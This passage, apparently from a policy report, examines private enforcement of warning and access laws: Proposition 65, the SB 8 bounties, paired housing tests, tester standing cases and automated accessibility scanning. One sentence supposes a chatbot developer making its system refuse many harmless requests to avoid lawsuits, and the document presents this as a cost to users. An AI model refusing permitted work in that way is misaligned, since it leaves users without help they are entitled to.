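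If warnings appear everywhere, people may stop reading them. California's regulators named this "warning fatigue" as a possible side effect when they considered exempting acrylamide in cooked food. The evidence for it is weaker than its familiarity suggests. The economist Kip Viscusi ran tests when the law was new and found the opposite problem, with consumers treating the warnings as equivalent to those on tobacco. His main criticism was that the same words cover very different risks. He told the Los Angeles Times that the cancer risk from a bikini with a warning tag might be about 1 in 7 million, far below the law's threshold of 1 in 100,000.

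Warning fatigue would also weaken the incentive to redesign products. Companies remove chemicals largely because they think a cancer label will frighten customers, and each needless label makes the next one less frightening. The companies Ohayon interviewed still disliked the label after more than three decades of warnings, so the effect has evidently not gone very far among large brands. But the harm from a needless warning falls on consumers and the law, and hardly at all on the company that posts it. A chatbot developer that made its system refuse many harmless requests to avoid suits would similarly shift the burden to its users.

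### Warnings and the First Amendment

Blanket warnings have also helped businesses defeat parts of Proposition 65 in court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a business say something. Under the more lenient of two tests, the state can require a purely factual and uncontroversial statement if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome. Otherwise, the state must show that the requirement directly advances its interest and goes no further than necessary.

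In May 2025, a federal judge ruled that the acrylamide warnings failed both tests. Acrylamide causes cancer in rodents at high doses, and several scientific agencies call it a probable or likely human carcinogen, but experts disagree about whether the amounts in food endanger people. The judge held that even a warning that merely quoted an agency's finding accurately was misleading, because shoppers would conclude that the food raised their own risk of cancer. He added that the state could publicize its view through its website or advertising.

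Because of the private suits, the judge rejected the state's argument that nobody was forcing companies to warn about foods below the threshold. Enforcers had sent 686 notices about acrylamide since the case began in 2019, and a company that could prove its product was safe might still have to pay for a defense. He therefore treated even a legally unnecessary warning as compelled by the state. The enforcers' repeated notices thus helped businesses show that they could challenge the law. The Attorney General appealed in June 2025, and the parties scheduled mediation for February 2026, according to Garabetian and colleagues.

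Another judge in the same federal district reached a similar result in August 2025 for titanium dioxide, a white pigment, in cosmetics. California had listed only airborne particles of the pigment, after studies found lung tumors in rats that inhaled them. Morgan Lewis' *Court Holds Prop 65 TiO2 Warning Violates First Amendment in Cosmetics* (2025) reports that the judge found no evidence that the pigment in these products causes cancer in people.

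Enforcers had meanwhile found another chemical in the same products. *A Clean Break* (Jackman and Banks, 2026) reports that they sent more than 1,000 notices about diethanolamine, an ingredient or impurity in some shampoos and lotions, and that companies had to choose among reformulating, warning, settling and going to court. In June 2026 the Attorney General agreed to a judgment against the state. The *Order Regarding Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2026) bars him, and anyone acting in concert with him, from filing new suits over diethanolamine warnings in cosmetics. The order does not mention private enforcers, who had filed nearly all the claims, but Greenberg Traurig nevertheless expects it to end their cases.

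Each of these rulings covers one chemical in one kind of product, and together they have shifted enforcement elsewhere more than they have reduced it. Greenberg Traurig counted over 2,600 Proposition 65 notices in roughly the first half of 2026, close to the previous year's pace. Warnings about disputed risks are much more vulnerable to such rulings than disclosures of plain facts are. A legislature that wants private parties to enforce a disclosure rule would do well to require a statement that the company cannot dispute.

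### Cosmetic repairs

Some companies make a change that helps settle a claim but barely affects the underlying problem. The Los Angeles Times found that a $100,000 settlement over lead in salsa required neither less lead nor a warning. The company changed the serving size on the label from a tablespoon to a teaspoon, which reduced the calculated exposure per serving. Another company agreed to pay $40,000 and change the preheating instructions for frozen potatoes that contained acrylamide, but the Attorney General declared the settlement unenforceable.

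Nineteen tea companies, led by Starbucks, settled a Proposition 65 suit by agreeing to a limit on lead in brewed tea. The Attorney General then revealed that 15 of the 19 had never exceeded that limit in the plaintiff's own tests. Most could therefore go on selling the same tea. The judge still approved the settlement, which included $480,000 for the plaintiff's lawyers. The lawyers maintained that tea below the limit could still violate Proposition 65 and that they had other tests with higher results.

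Two more tea companies later offered $58,500 each to settle similar claims, although their products also met the new limit. This time the same judge rejected the settlements and dismissed the cases. Paying to settle makes sense as insurance, because a court-approved limit protects a seller against future enforcers as well as the current one. A lenient limit serves this purpose better than a strict one.

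Website owners can buy a ready-made cosmetic repair called an accessibility widget, which is software they add to a site with a line or two of code. It usually displays a menu of options, such as larger text. Some versions also try to correct the page's code automatically for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. But many faults need human judgment to fix. A program can detect that a picture has no description, but it may not write the description a shopper needs.

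Widgets do not prevent all suits. UsableNet counted 444 digital accessibility suits in March 2026, and in 114 of them, about a quarter, the defendant already had a widget or similar tool. These figures do not show whether widgets make a suit more or less likely, because UsableNet does not give the share of comparable sites that have them. If half of those sites had widgets, a quarter of the suits would suggest some protection, and if a tenth had them, it would suggest the opposite.

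In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered accessiBe, a large widget company, to pay $1 million, which is stronger evidence that at least one vendor oversold its product. The FTC alleged that accessiBe had falsely claimed its widget could make any website meet the main accessibility guidelines, and had presented paid reviews as independent. The case concerned advertising, so it does not measure how much widgets help or hinder disabled users, but it suggests that some site owners bought widgets because they believed they were buying full compliance.

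A small-business owner who receives a complaint usually cannot judge whether a repair is good, and a cheap product that promises to end the problem is hard to resist. The risk of buying one is greatest when the rule is technical and the owner never uses the feature in question.

### Withdrawal

Some businesses leave the market. BJ's Wholesale Club, a discount chain based in Massachusetts, stopped selling merchandise online to Californians because it was not confident that its products carried the right Proposition 65 labels. The owner of Grass Family Hemp, a one-man company in Colorado, closed his business after a claim that cost him $5,000. He told the Los Angeles Times he had explained to the plaintiff's lawyer that the law did not cover a company as small as his. These two anecdotes from 2020 do not show how many companies withdraw. Withdrawals are especially hard to count because a company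 that never enters a market leaves no record.

Much better measurements exist for a Texas abortion law, although in that case the legislature wanted providers to stop. Senate Bill 8 (SB 8) took effect on September 1, 2021, and prohibited abortion after a doctor could detect cardiac activity in the embryo, usually at about six weeks of pregnancy. State officials could not enforce the ban, but almost any private person could sue someone who performed a prohibited abortion or helped a patient obtain one. A successful plaintiff would receive at least $10,000 per abortion, with no upper limit, plus lawyers' fees. Defendants could not recover their fees even if they won.

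Texas clinics largely stopped providing abortions after the six-week point but continued to provide earlier ones. State health records show that abortions fell by about 60%, from about 5,400 in August 2021 to about 2,200 in September. Some patients may have rushed to get appointments in August, which would exaggerate the drop, but researchers at the University of Texas at Austin found that the September number was also about half that of a year earlier. The total number of abortions among Texans fell by less, since nearly 1,400 Texans a month went to nearby states for abortions during the rest of 2021, according to the same research group, and others ordered pills by mail.

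Hardly anyone sued under SB 8. The best-known suits followed a newspaper article in which Alan Braid, a San Antonio doctor, announced that he had deliberately performed a prohibited abortion. Someone who looked only at court records would therefore think the law was almost unused, even though it changed what clinics did within days. This is an extreme example of the earlier result that the number of suits is a poor measure of deterrence.

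The size of the threat explains much of the response. Under SB 8, a clinic that performed 100 prohibited abortions a month would have risked at least $1 million a month in damages. Even if plaintiffs had sued over only 5% of them, the clinic would have expected to pay $50,000 a month plus both sides' lawyers' fees. The minimum award also mattered, because a judge who ruled against a clinic could not go below $10,000, while judges can set a low penalty under Proposition 65.

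Clinics also could not rely on a favorable court order. The Supreme Court's precedents still protected abortion well beyond six weeks, and in October 2021 a federal judge suspended the law, but an appeals court reinstated it two days later. Many clinics had not resumed the prohibited procedures during those two days, because SB 8 allowed suits over abortions performed under an order that a higher court later reversed. The law's validity remained uncertain because clinics mostly complied, which left few suits in which a judge could rule on it.

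Supporters of SB 8 saw the clinics' response as compliance, and opponents saw it as the loss of a constitutional right. On either view, an uncapped bounty with a high minimum can stop an activity with almost no litigation. That is useful to a legislature that wants the activity to end, but if it only wants a service to improve, the same threat could lead providers to drop the service, especially when they cannot be sure of obeying the rule every time. Clinics could avoid liability by refusing appointments after a certain point in pregnancy, but a business that may break a rule by accident in any of a million transactions has no similarly simple way to stay within the law, short of leaving the market.

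## Tester plaintiffs and paired tests

The threat of a lawsuit deters only violations that someone can detect. A renter who hears that an apartment is gone can't tell whether the agent then offered it to the next caller. Fair-housing groups therefore send testers, who pose as renters or buyers and record what agents tell each of them. Many serial ADA plaintiffs also call themselves testers, but they check a building or website against a written rule rather than comparing how different customers are treated.

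### Two people, one apartment

A paired test is a small controlled experiment. A coordinator picks an advertised apartment and sends two people to ask about it, for example one white and one Black. The testers are the same gender and close in age, and the coordinator assigns them incomes, debts, jobs and families that make them equally qualified to rent the apartment. Each tester records what the agent said and showed, without consulting the other tester or judging whether the agent discriminated.

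*Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) describes a test in which an agent showed a white man the two-bedroom apartment he asked about and also a one-bedroom. Two hours later, the same office told a Hispanic tester that nothing was available. That looks like discrimination, but other customers could have taken both apartments in the meantime.

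One paired test proves little. Suppose researchers run 100 of them. The white tester does better in 30, the Black tester does better in 20, and the agent treats both the same in 50. The Black testers' 20 better results presumably come from luck, such as an apartment becoming free between the visits. White testers should be lucky about as often, so luck explains roughly 20 of their 30 better results, and the other 10 or so reflect discrimination. Any one of those 30 pairs, taken alone, therefore has about a one-in-three chance of reflecting discrimination.

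Turner, Ross and colleagues (2002), in *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets*, called the 30% in such an example the gross measure and the 10% the net measure:

net measure = share of tests favoring the white tester − share favoring the minority tester.

The gross measure is roughly an upper limit on discrimination because it includes differences in treatment that arose by chance. The net measure is a lower limit because some agents may deliberately favor minority customers, and subtracting those cases cancels out an equal number in which agents favored white customers.

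Researchers in Baltimore and Miami measured luck directly by adding a third tester of the same race as one of the first two. Race could not explain any difference in treatment between the two testers of the same race. Turner, Ross and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets*, a supplement to the earlier volume, that luck accounted for most, if not all, of the cases in which the minority tester did better. The number of tests was small, but the result supports the net measure.

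A fair-housing group that suspects one landlord can repeat the test. If the white tester would be favored by chance in 20% of visits, four such results in a row would occur by chance about once in 625 attempts, provided the visits are independent. Researchers who want to measure discrimination across a whole market spread their tests over many randomly chosen advertisements. With 1,000 tests and a true rate of 20%, the measured rate would normally be within about 2.5 percentage points of the true one. Such a study shows how common discrimination is but proves little about any one landlord or agent.

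The 2012 study also checked whether agents were responding to race. Coders listened to recordings of the testers without seeing them. Agents more often refused appointments to Black and Asian testers whom the coders could readily identify by name and voice than to those they took for white. A flaw in how researchers matched the pairs would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

### Three national studies

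The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has paid for national paired tests about once a decade since 1977. The 1989 study included 3,800 tests in 25 metropolitan areas, the 2000 study included 4,600 in 23, and the 2012 study included more than 8,000 in 28.

| Who was looking | White tester consistently favored, 1989 | White tester consistently favored, 2000 | Fewer homes the agent mentioned, 2012 | Fewer homes the agent showed, 2012 |
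|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 26.4% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Hispanic renters | Not significantly different from 2000 | 25.7% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Black buyers | 29.0% | 17.0% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Hispanic buyers | 26.8% | 19.7% | No significant difference | No significant difference |

"Consistently favored" means the white tester did better on at least one point and the minority tester did better on none. This is a gross measure, so it includes some differences that arose by chance. The 2012 figures compare numbers of homes, so they can't be read as a continuation of the trend. The 2012 study also found that agents told Asian renters about 9.8% fewer homes than white renters, and Asian buyers about 15.5% fewer than white buyers.

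The definition can change the rate a great deal. *Housing Discrimination Study Synthesis* (Turner, Struyk and Yinger, 1991) found that Black renters were treated less favorably at some stage in 46% of tests in 1989. A statistical model used to separate discrimination from chance raised the estimate to 53%. The 26.4% in the table comes from the same tests under the stricter definition. In 1991 the researchers rejected net measures as too low, but by 2012 they preferred them, because further analysis suggested that the gross figures included a lot of chance differences. Anyone who reports a violation rate for an AI system will face similar choices about what to count.

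Agents have become much less likely to turn minority customers away outright. In 1989 an agent had an estimated 11% chance of systematically denying a Black renter any access to available homes. In 2012 agents gave Black and white renters appointments about equally often, but still told Black renters about one fewer home for every five visits.

Some agents may have switched to discrimination that is harder to prove. Between 1989 and 2000, overall discrimination against Black buyers fell, but agents became more likely to steer Black and white buyers to different neighborhoods. Manufacturers made a similar switch when they replaced a listed chemical with a similar unlisted one, though the tests cannot show whether fear of lawsuits caused agents to change.

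All these figures probably understate discrimination because the tests cover only the first contact between an agent and a well-qualified customer. They miss discrimination in mortgage applications or lease negotiations.

### Whether enforcement reduced discrimination

Congress strengthened the Fair Housing Act in 1988, and the 1989 tests gave researchers a baseline for measuring the effect. But the new law applied everywhere, which left no comparison group. Ross and Galster (2005), in *Fair Housing Enforcement and Changes in Discrimination between 1989 and 2000*, compared metropolitan areas with different amounts of enforcement during the 1990s. They counted state and local enforcement that HUD supported through two programs. One program gave private groups dozens of grants to test agents and sue over suspicious results, according to *The Evolving Challenges of Fair Housing Since 1968*.

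Ross and Galster found that discrimination against Black renters and buyers fell more in areas with more enforcement, especially where courts awarded more money. They found no such pattern for Hispanic home seekers, but there was much less enforcement on their behalf. The finding about court awards fits the economic models.

The study reports a correlation across few places. The 2000 national sample included tests for discrimination against Black home seekers in 16 areas and against Hispanic home seekers in 10. The estimates for each area are also imprecise. The 4,600 tests across 23 areas average 200 per area, or about 100 each for renting and buying. At a true rate of 20%, 100 tests leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, larger than the national decline for Black renters.

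Enforcement may also have been heaviest where discrimination was worst, and those areas had the most room to improve. Or local attitudes may have both increased enforcement and reduced discrimination. Discrimination against Hispanic buyers fell by seven points despite little enforcement, which suggests that other factors can reduce it. Ross and Galster called their study exploratory, and it offers modest support for the view that testing and suing reduce discrimination. It also concerns grant-funded groups and public agencies, which choose their cases differently from a serial plaintiff who lives on settlements.

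### What an ADA tester's visit proves

An ADA tester can work alone because many access rules set a fixed standard. If a doorway must be 32 inches wide and is only 28, anyone with a tape measure can show that it is too narrow. Federal rules also require hotels to describe their accessible features in enough detail for guests with disabilities to judge whether a room suits them. A screenshot can show that a hotel's website has no such description.

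One observation can therefore prove a violation, which one paired test rarely does. Some access rules are less clear-cut. The owner of an older building has to remove a barrier only if that is readily achievable, and measurements alone can't establish whether it is.

A single visit is not evidence of how common violations are, because the tester chose where to look. For example, a list of 600 hotels with deficient websites doesn't show what share of hotels comply. A missing accessibility description also doesn't mean that the rooms are inaccessible or that a traveler lost a booking. In a paired test, the agent believes that both testers are real customers, so the result is good evidence of what real customers would experience.

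Paired testers write separate reports, which makes it hard for either to invent a difference. An ADA tester who expects to profit from a suit has no similar check, so photographs and measurements matter more.

The evidence needed to show a violation of an AI conduct rule depends on the rule. One transcript can show that a chatbot claimed to be human, but showing that it gives worse answers to Black users would take many matched pairs of conversations. Running those conversations would still be much cheaper than sending people to rental offices.

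### Three Supreme Court cases on standing

In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a tester who wants no apartment and expects to hear a lie is injured by hearing one. Housing Opportunities Made Equal, a nonprofit group in Richmond, Virginia, had sent a Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, and a white tester, Kent Willis, to ask about apartments that Havens owned. According to their complaint, Havens told Coleman on four occasions that it had no apartments, while telling white testers that it did.

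In Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that Coleman, a Black tester who was falsely told that no apartments were available, had standing to sue. The Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing, and the Court held that a false answer violated that right even if she expected it and did not want to move. Willis, a white tester, had no standing as a tester because Havens had told him the truth. The fair housing group that sued with them could seek damages if the discrimination had impaired its counseling work and drained its resources. Coleman's own claim as a tester still failed because she had missed the 180-day deadline.

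The Court has since made it harder for organizations to establish standing. In 2024, in a case about abortion pills, it ruled that a group cannot do so simply by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made it harder to sue for statutory damages over a violation that had no further consequences. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists because their names resembled those on a government list. The class had 8,185 members, but the company had sent misleading reports to other businesses about only 1,853 of them. The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 could not recover damages over the false flags, because an error that stayed in the company's files had caused them no concrete harm. Congress can create a legal right and set a sum for violating it, but a plaintiff in federal court must still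 show a real injury.

The third case involved Deborah Laufer, a wheelchair user in Florida who had filed more than 600 suits in five years against hotels whose websites lacked accessibility information. One suit concerned an inn in Maine that she eventually said she had no plans to visit. The hotel cited *TransUnion* in its defense, but in 2022 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maine, let her sue. The court reasoned that deliberately checking whether a hotel obeys the law does not make the resulting injury less real, according to ABA Journal's *Disability law 'tester' can sue hotel, despite no intentions of staying there*.

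By then, the First, Fourth and Eleventh Circuits had ruled that Deborah Laufer had standing, and the Second, Fifth and Tenth had ruled that she did not. In the Eleventh Circuit case, *Deborah Laufer v. Arpan LLC* (2022), she claimed that viewing a hotel's website had caused her "frustration and humiliation." Judge Newsom wrote the court's opinion and a separate one warning that testers exercise enforcement discretion that belongs to the executive branch.

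The Supreme Court took up *Acheson Hotels, LLC v. Laufer* (2023) to resolve the split, but it dismissed the case as moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute, and vacated the First Circuit's ruling. Laufer had dropped her pending suits after a trial court suspended one of her lawyers. The suspension followed a report that found he had demanded $10,000 in fees per case while using boilerplate complaints, and had paid six-figure sums to the father of Laufer's grandchild for investigations that never took place. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, an appeals court had overturned the suspension because the lawyer had not received adequate notice of all the charges, but disciplinary proceedings were still pending.

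Justice Thomas alone would have decided whether Laufer had standing, and he would have ruled against her. He distinguished *Havens* on the ground that the Fair Housing Act creates a right to truthful information, while the ADA only prohibits discrimination. Even if a regulation did give Laufer a right to information about hotel rooms, he thought the missing information didn't matter to her because she had no plans to book a room.

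On this reasoning, testers would have a better claim under an AI law that gives each user a right to a truthful answer about whether a chatbot is human than under one that only requires companies to post a notice. A company could still cite *TransUnion* to argue that a tester who already knew the answer suffered no harm.

### How federal courts have divided since

With the First Circuit's decision no longer in force, two appeals courts still accept hotel website testers as plaintiffs and three reject them. In *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, the accessibility consultant Nakata (2026) identified three notable digital accessibility rulings from that month, none of which made new law. Nakata concluded that the outcome of such a case depends on where the plaintiff files it.

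The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, takes a middle position. In *Langer v. Kiser* (2023), a serial plaintiff had visited a lobster shop whose parking lot had no van-accessible space. The court held that his motive was irrelevant to standing. But a plaintiff who wants an injunction must know about a barrier and show that it is likely to cause future injury.

In *Gilbert v. 7-Eleven, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld statutory damages under California's Unruh Act for Darren Gilbert, who used a prosthetic leg and a wheelchair. According to a legal blog's comment on the case, he had gone to the store hoping to find barriers and had filed 70 other ADA suits. The comment notes that the statute does not mention intent and that the barriers he met injured him.

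Another serial plaintiff, Garcia, had to pay $36,775 in defendants' legal fees because he lacked a genuine intent to return. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Federal appeals court affirms serial ADA filer must repay attorney fees*, he should have known his evidence was too weak because courts had already dismissed nearly identical suits of his for lack of standing. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in an unpublished decision, which does not bind later courts. Testers in that circuit can seek out barriers, but those who sue only under the ADA, and so cannot claim damages, need a credible plan to return.

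The same court has been stricter about privacy claims. In August 2025 it ruled that Ashley Popa could not sue over routine tracking of her activity on a website, because the software had not collected embarrassing, intimate or sensitive information, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Popa v. PSP Group LLC*. The Chamber's *Healy v. Milliman, Inc* reports that in January 2026 the court held that every member of a class seeking damages must show standing at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides whether a case needs a trial. The Chamber had supported the defendants in both cases. The second ruling could make large class actions much more expensive, since a law firm can no longer assume that a violation harmed everyone it affected.

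The Fifth Circuit, which had already rejected Laufer, also applied standing rules strictly in an August 2026 case that did not involve testers. Law360's *5th Circ. Restores Parts Of Hotly Contested Texas Voter Law* reports that the court threw out most of a challenge to a Texas election law that opponents said made voting harder for people with disabilities. All these limits apply only in federal court, and some plaintiffs have moved to state courts.

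### The case for and against testers

Testers are most valuable where victims cannot see the violation. In 2012 agents showed Black buyers about one fewer home than white buyers for every three visits. No individual buyer could notice or prove a difference that small. Turner and colleagues therefore urged HUD to fund more testing and rely less on complaints. They added that agents are more likely to obey the law when they know testing is under way. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. The closest evidence available is Ross and Galster's correlation.

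This argument is weaker for ADA testers, since a wheelchair user can see a flight of steps. But few customers think a lawsuit is worth the trouble, as Bagenstos explained. A traveler who cannot find information about accessible rooms will probably telephone the hotel or book another one, and the website stays as it is. Supporters of ADA testers also argue that the lack of information is itself an injury. In *Standing at the Crossroads*, Tedisco would grant standing for that injury or for the stigma a disabled person experiences.

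Opponents reply that a tester with no travel plans has lost nothing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Acheson Hotels, LLC v. Laufer* describes such plaintiffs as "uninjured." Compliance data could show whether a violation affects real customers, and paired tests do this fairly well, but the data cannot settle what the law should count as an injury. For hotel websites, it would be useful to know how many disabled travelers visited the sites that Laufer sued over, and nobody appears to have measured this.

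Thomas also objected that private plaintiffs have no reason to use discretion. An official could have told the Maine inn about its website, and the inn could have added a line saying that it had no accessible rooms. Stephenson made the same point about broad statutes, and the fee demands in Laufer's cases support it. A $10,000 demand is hard to justify by the harm a missing sentence caused, but businesses will not add the sentence if nobody enforces the rule.

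Critics also say that testers pick easy targets. Laufer found hundreds of defendants without leaving home, and the records of parking-lot and lead-testing claims show that those plaintiffs also favored violations that are easy to find. McBain's finding that most frequent filers tailor their complaints to each business suggests that the barriers are often real, but it isn't evidence that they are the most important ones. A group with a grant can test where it suspects the worst discrimination, even if many of its tests find nothing, while a plaintiff who earns money only from violations cannot afford many visits to businesses that comply.

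Testers may be better than other plaintiffs at checking whether defendants keep their promises. Laufer said in court papers that she recorded the date by which each hotel had agreed to fix its website and checked the site again that day. This kind of follow-up is probably most realistic for violations that a tester can see on a screen, since checking a website takes a few minutes and a ramp may be a long drive away.

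## Automated detection of violations

Software now finds many of the violations that private enforcers pursue, and language models help write the complaints. A program can check thousands of websites in a day, while a human tester checks them one at a time. Whether this automation improves compliance depends on how accurate the software is and on what enforcers ask violators to do.

### How a scanner finds a missing description

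Suppose an online shop shows a picture of each pair of shoes it sells. A blind shopper's screen reader relies on a short description of each picture stored in the page's code. If the developer left the description out, the shopper may hear nothing useful about the shoes. A widely used accessibility checker such as axe-core opens the page in a browser and reports each picture that has no description. It gives the same result every time and shows where the fault is, so a plaintiff can copy the result into a complaint.

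The scanner checks whether a description exists, but it can't reliably judge whether the description helps anyone. A developer could label every shoe picture "image" and pass. Useless descriptions can also pass by accident. *CodeA11y* (Mowar, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 16 developers with no accessibility training edited real websites, partly with the help of an AI coding assistant. Some overlooked the assistant's reminders to replace placeholder descriptions with real ones.

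### What scanners catch and what they get wrong

Automated scanners miss many accessibility violations. Mowar and colleagues cited earlier research showing that automated tools often detect fewer than half of the violations of the main accessibility guidelines and also report false positives. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found that 14 detection tools for websites and apps could together recognize 31 of 55 known types of accessibility problem, or 56%. That figure doesn't measure the share of actual failures the tools would catch, because it counts only types.

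*LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues, 2026) tested axe-core and a language model, Kimi K2.5, on 331 web pages with known violations and 331 corrected pages. Axe-core flagged 93% of the faulty pages and the model flagged 94%. But only about half of the pages each tool flagged were faulty, which implies that each also flagged roughly nine in ten of the corrected pages. A program that flagged every page would have done about as well.

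The researchers acknowledged that some corrected pages probably still had violations, so many of those flags may have been right, and the test doesn't give a reliable false positive rate. But it shows that a pass or fail for a whole page is nearly useless for telling a bad website from a better one.

The tools disagreed more about particular faults. The model reported faults in the page's code, such as missing picture descriptions, in 91% of cases and axe-core did in 45%. Axe-core confirmed less than half of the model's reports. The researchers concluded that the model was reporting too many faults. This is plausible, but they treated axe-core's results as correct, so any real fault that only the model found would count as a mistake. The tools agreed much more often about faults of meaning, such as a button whose code gives it the wrong role. Stronger models released since then may do better.

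Even an accurate report may not describe a violation. The fault axe-core found on the most pages, 217, was content outside the labeled regions that help screen reader users navigate. The researchers listed keeping content inside those regions as a best practice recommended by axe-core's maker, not a requirement of the guidelines. Missing picture descriptions, which do violate the guidelines, appeared on 71 pages. The ADA also sets no technical standard for private websites, so failing the guidelines is evidence of a violation, not proof.

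The same model could repair pages for about 1.6 cents each. Its repairs cut the average number of faults from about 4 to 1.7, but only 26% of the repaired pages passed all of axe-core's checks, so most owners who used it would still have a website that failed a scan.

### When nearly every website fails

About 95% of the million home pages in WebAIM's 2025 survey failed its automated check. Seyfarth Shaw's *Federal Court Website Accessibility Lawsuit Filings Bounce Back in 2025* counts 3,117 federal website suits that year. Even if every defendant was in the survey, that is only about one suit for every 300 failing pages. A scan therefore does little to help a plaintiff decide whom to sue, and the plaintiff has to choose on other grounds. For someone who earns a living from settlements, the obvious choice is a company that will probably pay quickly.

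Law firms don't publish how they choose defendants, but some filing patterns suggest that they consider how receptive the courts are. New York fell from its usual second or third place to fourth in federal ADA filings in the first half of 2026. Vu and colleagues thought this was probably because federal judges there had become stricter about standing in website cases, so plaintiffs were filing in state court instead. If so, plaintiffs were responding to the courts rather than to the condition of the websites. California fits this explanation less well. Its federal courts still received far more suits than any other state's, although judges there have tried to discourage them by refusing to hear the state-law damages claims that usually come with them.

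An example shows how much the violation rate among businesses matters. Suppose a scanner flags 90% of websites that break a rule and 5% of those that follow it. Each year, law firms pick ten flagged sites at random and sue them.

| Per 1,000 websites | 960 break the rule | 20 break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Violators flagged | 864 | 18 |
| Compliant sites flagged | 2 | 49 |
| Share of flagged sites that break the rule | 99.8% | 27% |
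| A violator's chance of a suit in a year | 1.0% | 13.4% |
| A compliant site's chance of a suit in a year | 0.06% | 0.7% |

When nearly everyone breaks the rule, almost every suit is sound, but each violator is so unlikely to be sued that it has little incentive to comply. The same ten suits deter about 13 times as strongly when violations are rare, but 73% of the flagged sites have then done nothing wrong, so most of the suits will be mistaken unless someone checks the results by hand. Automated enforcement is therefore weakest at the start, when violations are most common, and needs the most human checking once they become rare.

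Fixing only some violations also does little for an owner, because the site stays on the list until the scanner can detect none. The easiest way to reach that point may be to label every picture "image," which is defensive compliance aimed at the software.

### Cookie banners, fonts and film downloads

Three campaigns outside disability law used automated detection but made very different demands. In May 2021 noyb, a privacy nonprofit in Vienna, sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies about their cookie banners, the pop-ups in which European websites ask permission to track visitors. EU law requires a free choice, but many banners had a button to accept tracking and none to refuse it. The group's software looked for such faults and generated the complaints, which its lawyers reviewed. Each company got instructions for fixing its banner and had a month to do so before noyb would complain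 to a data protection authority.

By noyb's count, companies corrected 42% of the violations within the month. But 82% of the companies still had at least one violation, and noyb filed 422 formal complaints that August. Noyb measured its own success and had no comparison group of sites that received no letter. Still, companies are unlikely to have made so many changes in one month by coincidence.

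In Germany, a similar kind of search led to demands for money. Google Fonts is a free library of typefaces. A website can store the fonts itself or have each visitor's browser fetch them from Google, which gives Google the visitor's IP address. In January 2022 a Munich court awarded one visitor €100 because a website had disclosed the visitor's address to Google in this way without consent. Website owners then received mass letters, many demanding €170 to settle.

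Berlin prosecutors investigated a lawyer and his client on suspicion of fraud and attempted extortion in at least 2,418 cases. They alleged that the two men had used software to find websites and then simulate visits by the client. About 2,000 recipients of their letters demanding payment had paid, and in December 2022 the authorities moved to seize €346,000. These figures don't show what share of recipients paid, because the 2,418 cases seem to involve mainly people who had paid or reported the letter to the police.

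In 2023 a Munich court ruled that a website owner owed nothing to the sender of one of the letters. The court reasoned that someone who sends a program to visit websites doesn't personally feel any unease about his data, and it found that the campaign was an abuse of the law. In 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court whether a person who deliberately provokes such a violation can claim damages for it. American judges face much the same question when they decide whether a tester has standing.

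Film companies in the United States use software to detect illegal file sharing. On BitTorrent, a common file-sharing system, people who download a film also send pieces of it to one another, so a monitoring program can join the exchange and record their internet addresses. The film's owner then sues an unnamed "John Doe" and asks the court to order the internet provider to identify the subscriber. Statutory damages for copyright infringement usually run from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

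The law professor Matthew Sag found in a 2015 study that suits against groups of John Does had become the most common kind of copyright case in several federal districts. In a 2018 article, he and Jake Haskell reported that John Doe suits over online infringement were roughly half of all federal copyright cases from 2014 to 2016. The share was still around half in 2024, mostly because of one adult film producer, Strike 3 Holdings.

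The software may record an internet address correctly and still lead to the wrong person, since relatives, guests and neighbors can share a connection. In a 2012 case in New York, the film company's own lawyer estimated that 30% of the subscribers whom providers named had not done the downloading. Sag and Haskell argued that plaintiffs set their demands just below the cost of a defense, so paying is cheaper than fighting even when the claim is false. Two lawyers behind Prenda Law uploaded films themselves to catch people who downloaded them, and both went to prison.

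### Why free notice worked differently

A company could satisfy noyb only by fixing its banner. This often meant changing some settings, and a company that fixed everything in time avoided a complaint. Someone who received a font letter could end the dispute by paying €170 without changing the website. Moving the fonts to the owner's server was usually easy, but it didn't cancel the claim over the earlier visit, and a lawyer's advice could easily cost more than €170. Some recipients probably moved the fonts anyway to avoid another letter, but nobody appears to have counted them. In the file-sharing suits, the download had already happened, so the defendant had nothing to fix.

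The comparison has weaknesses. The noyb campaign focused on heavily visited sites, while many of the font letters went to small businesses and clubs. A complaint to an authority that can impose large fines is also a serious threat, so noyb's results don't show that a polite request is enough. But they suggest that a warning produces more repairs when a repair is the only way to end the matter.

Donors support noyb, so it loses nothing when a warning leads a company to comply early. But ADA lawyers can lose their fee by giving a warning, as Bagenstos pointed out, so they are unlikely to copy noyb's approach unless a legislature requires notice or finds another way to pay for it.

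### Complaints written with AI

Language models have made it much easier to sue without a lawyer. Vu (2025) reported a 40% rise in federal ADA Title III suits by people representing themselves. A search of the Lex Machina database found 1,774 such suits in all of 2024 and 1,867 in the first nine months of 2025, so the monthly average rose from about 148 to 207. Seyfarth Shaw gives no separate figure for these suits in its count for the first half of 2026, and it connects the overall rise in filings with new plaintiffs' law firms, not with AI.

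The 40% increase is probably real, since the firm ran the same search for both years. But many of these suits may not be typical access cases. If the pace of the first nine months had continued, people without lawyers would have filed about 2,500 suits in 2025, or 29% of the firm's total of 8,667. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that people without lawyers filed only 5.3% of cases in the matching court category between 2015 and 2022.

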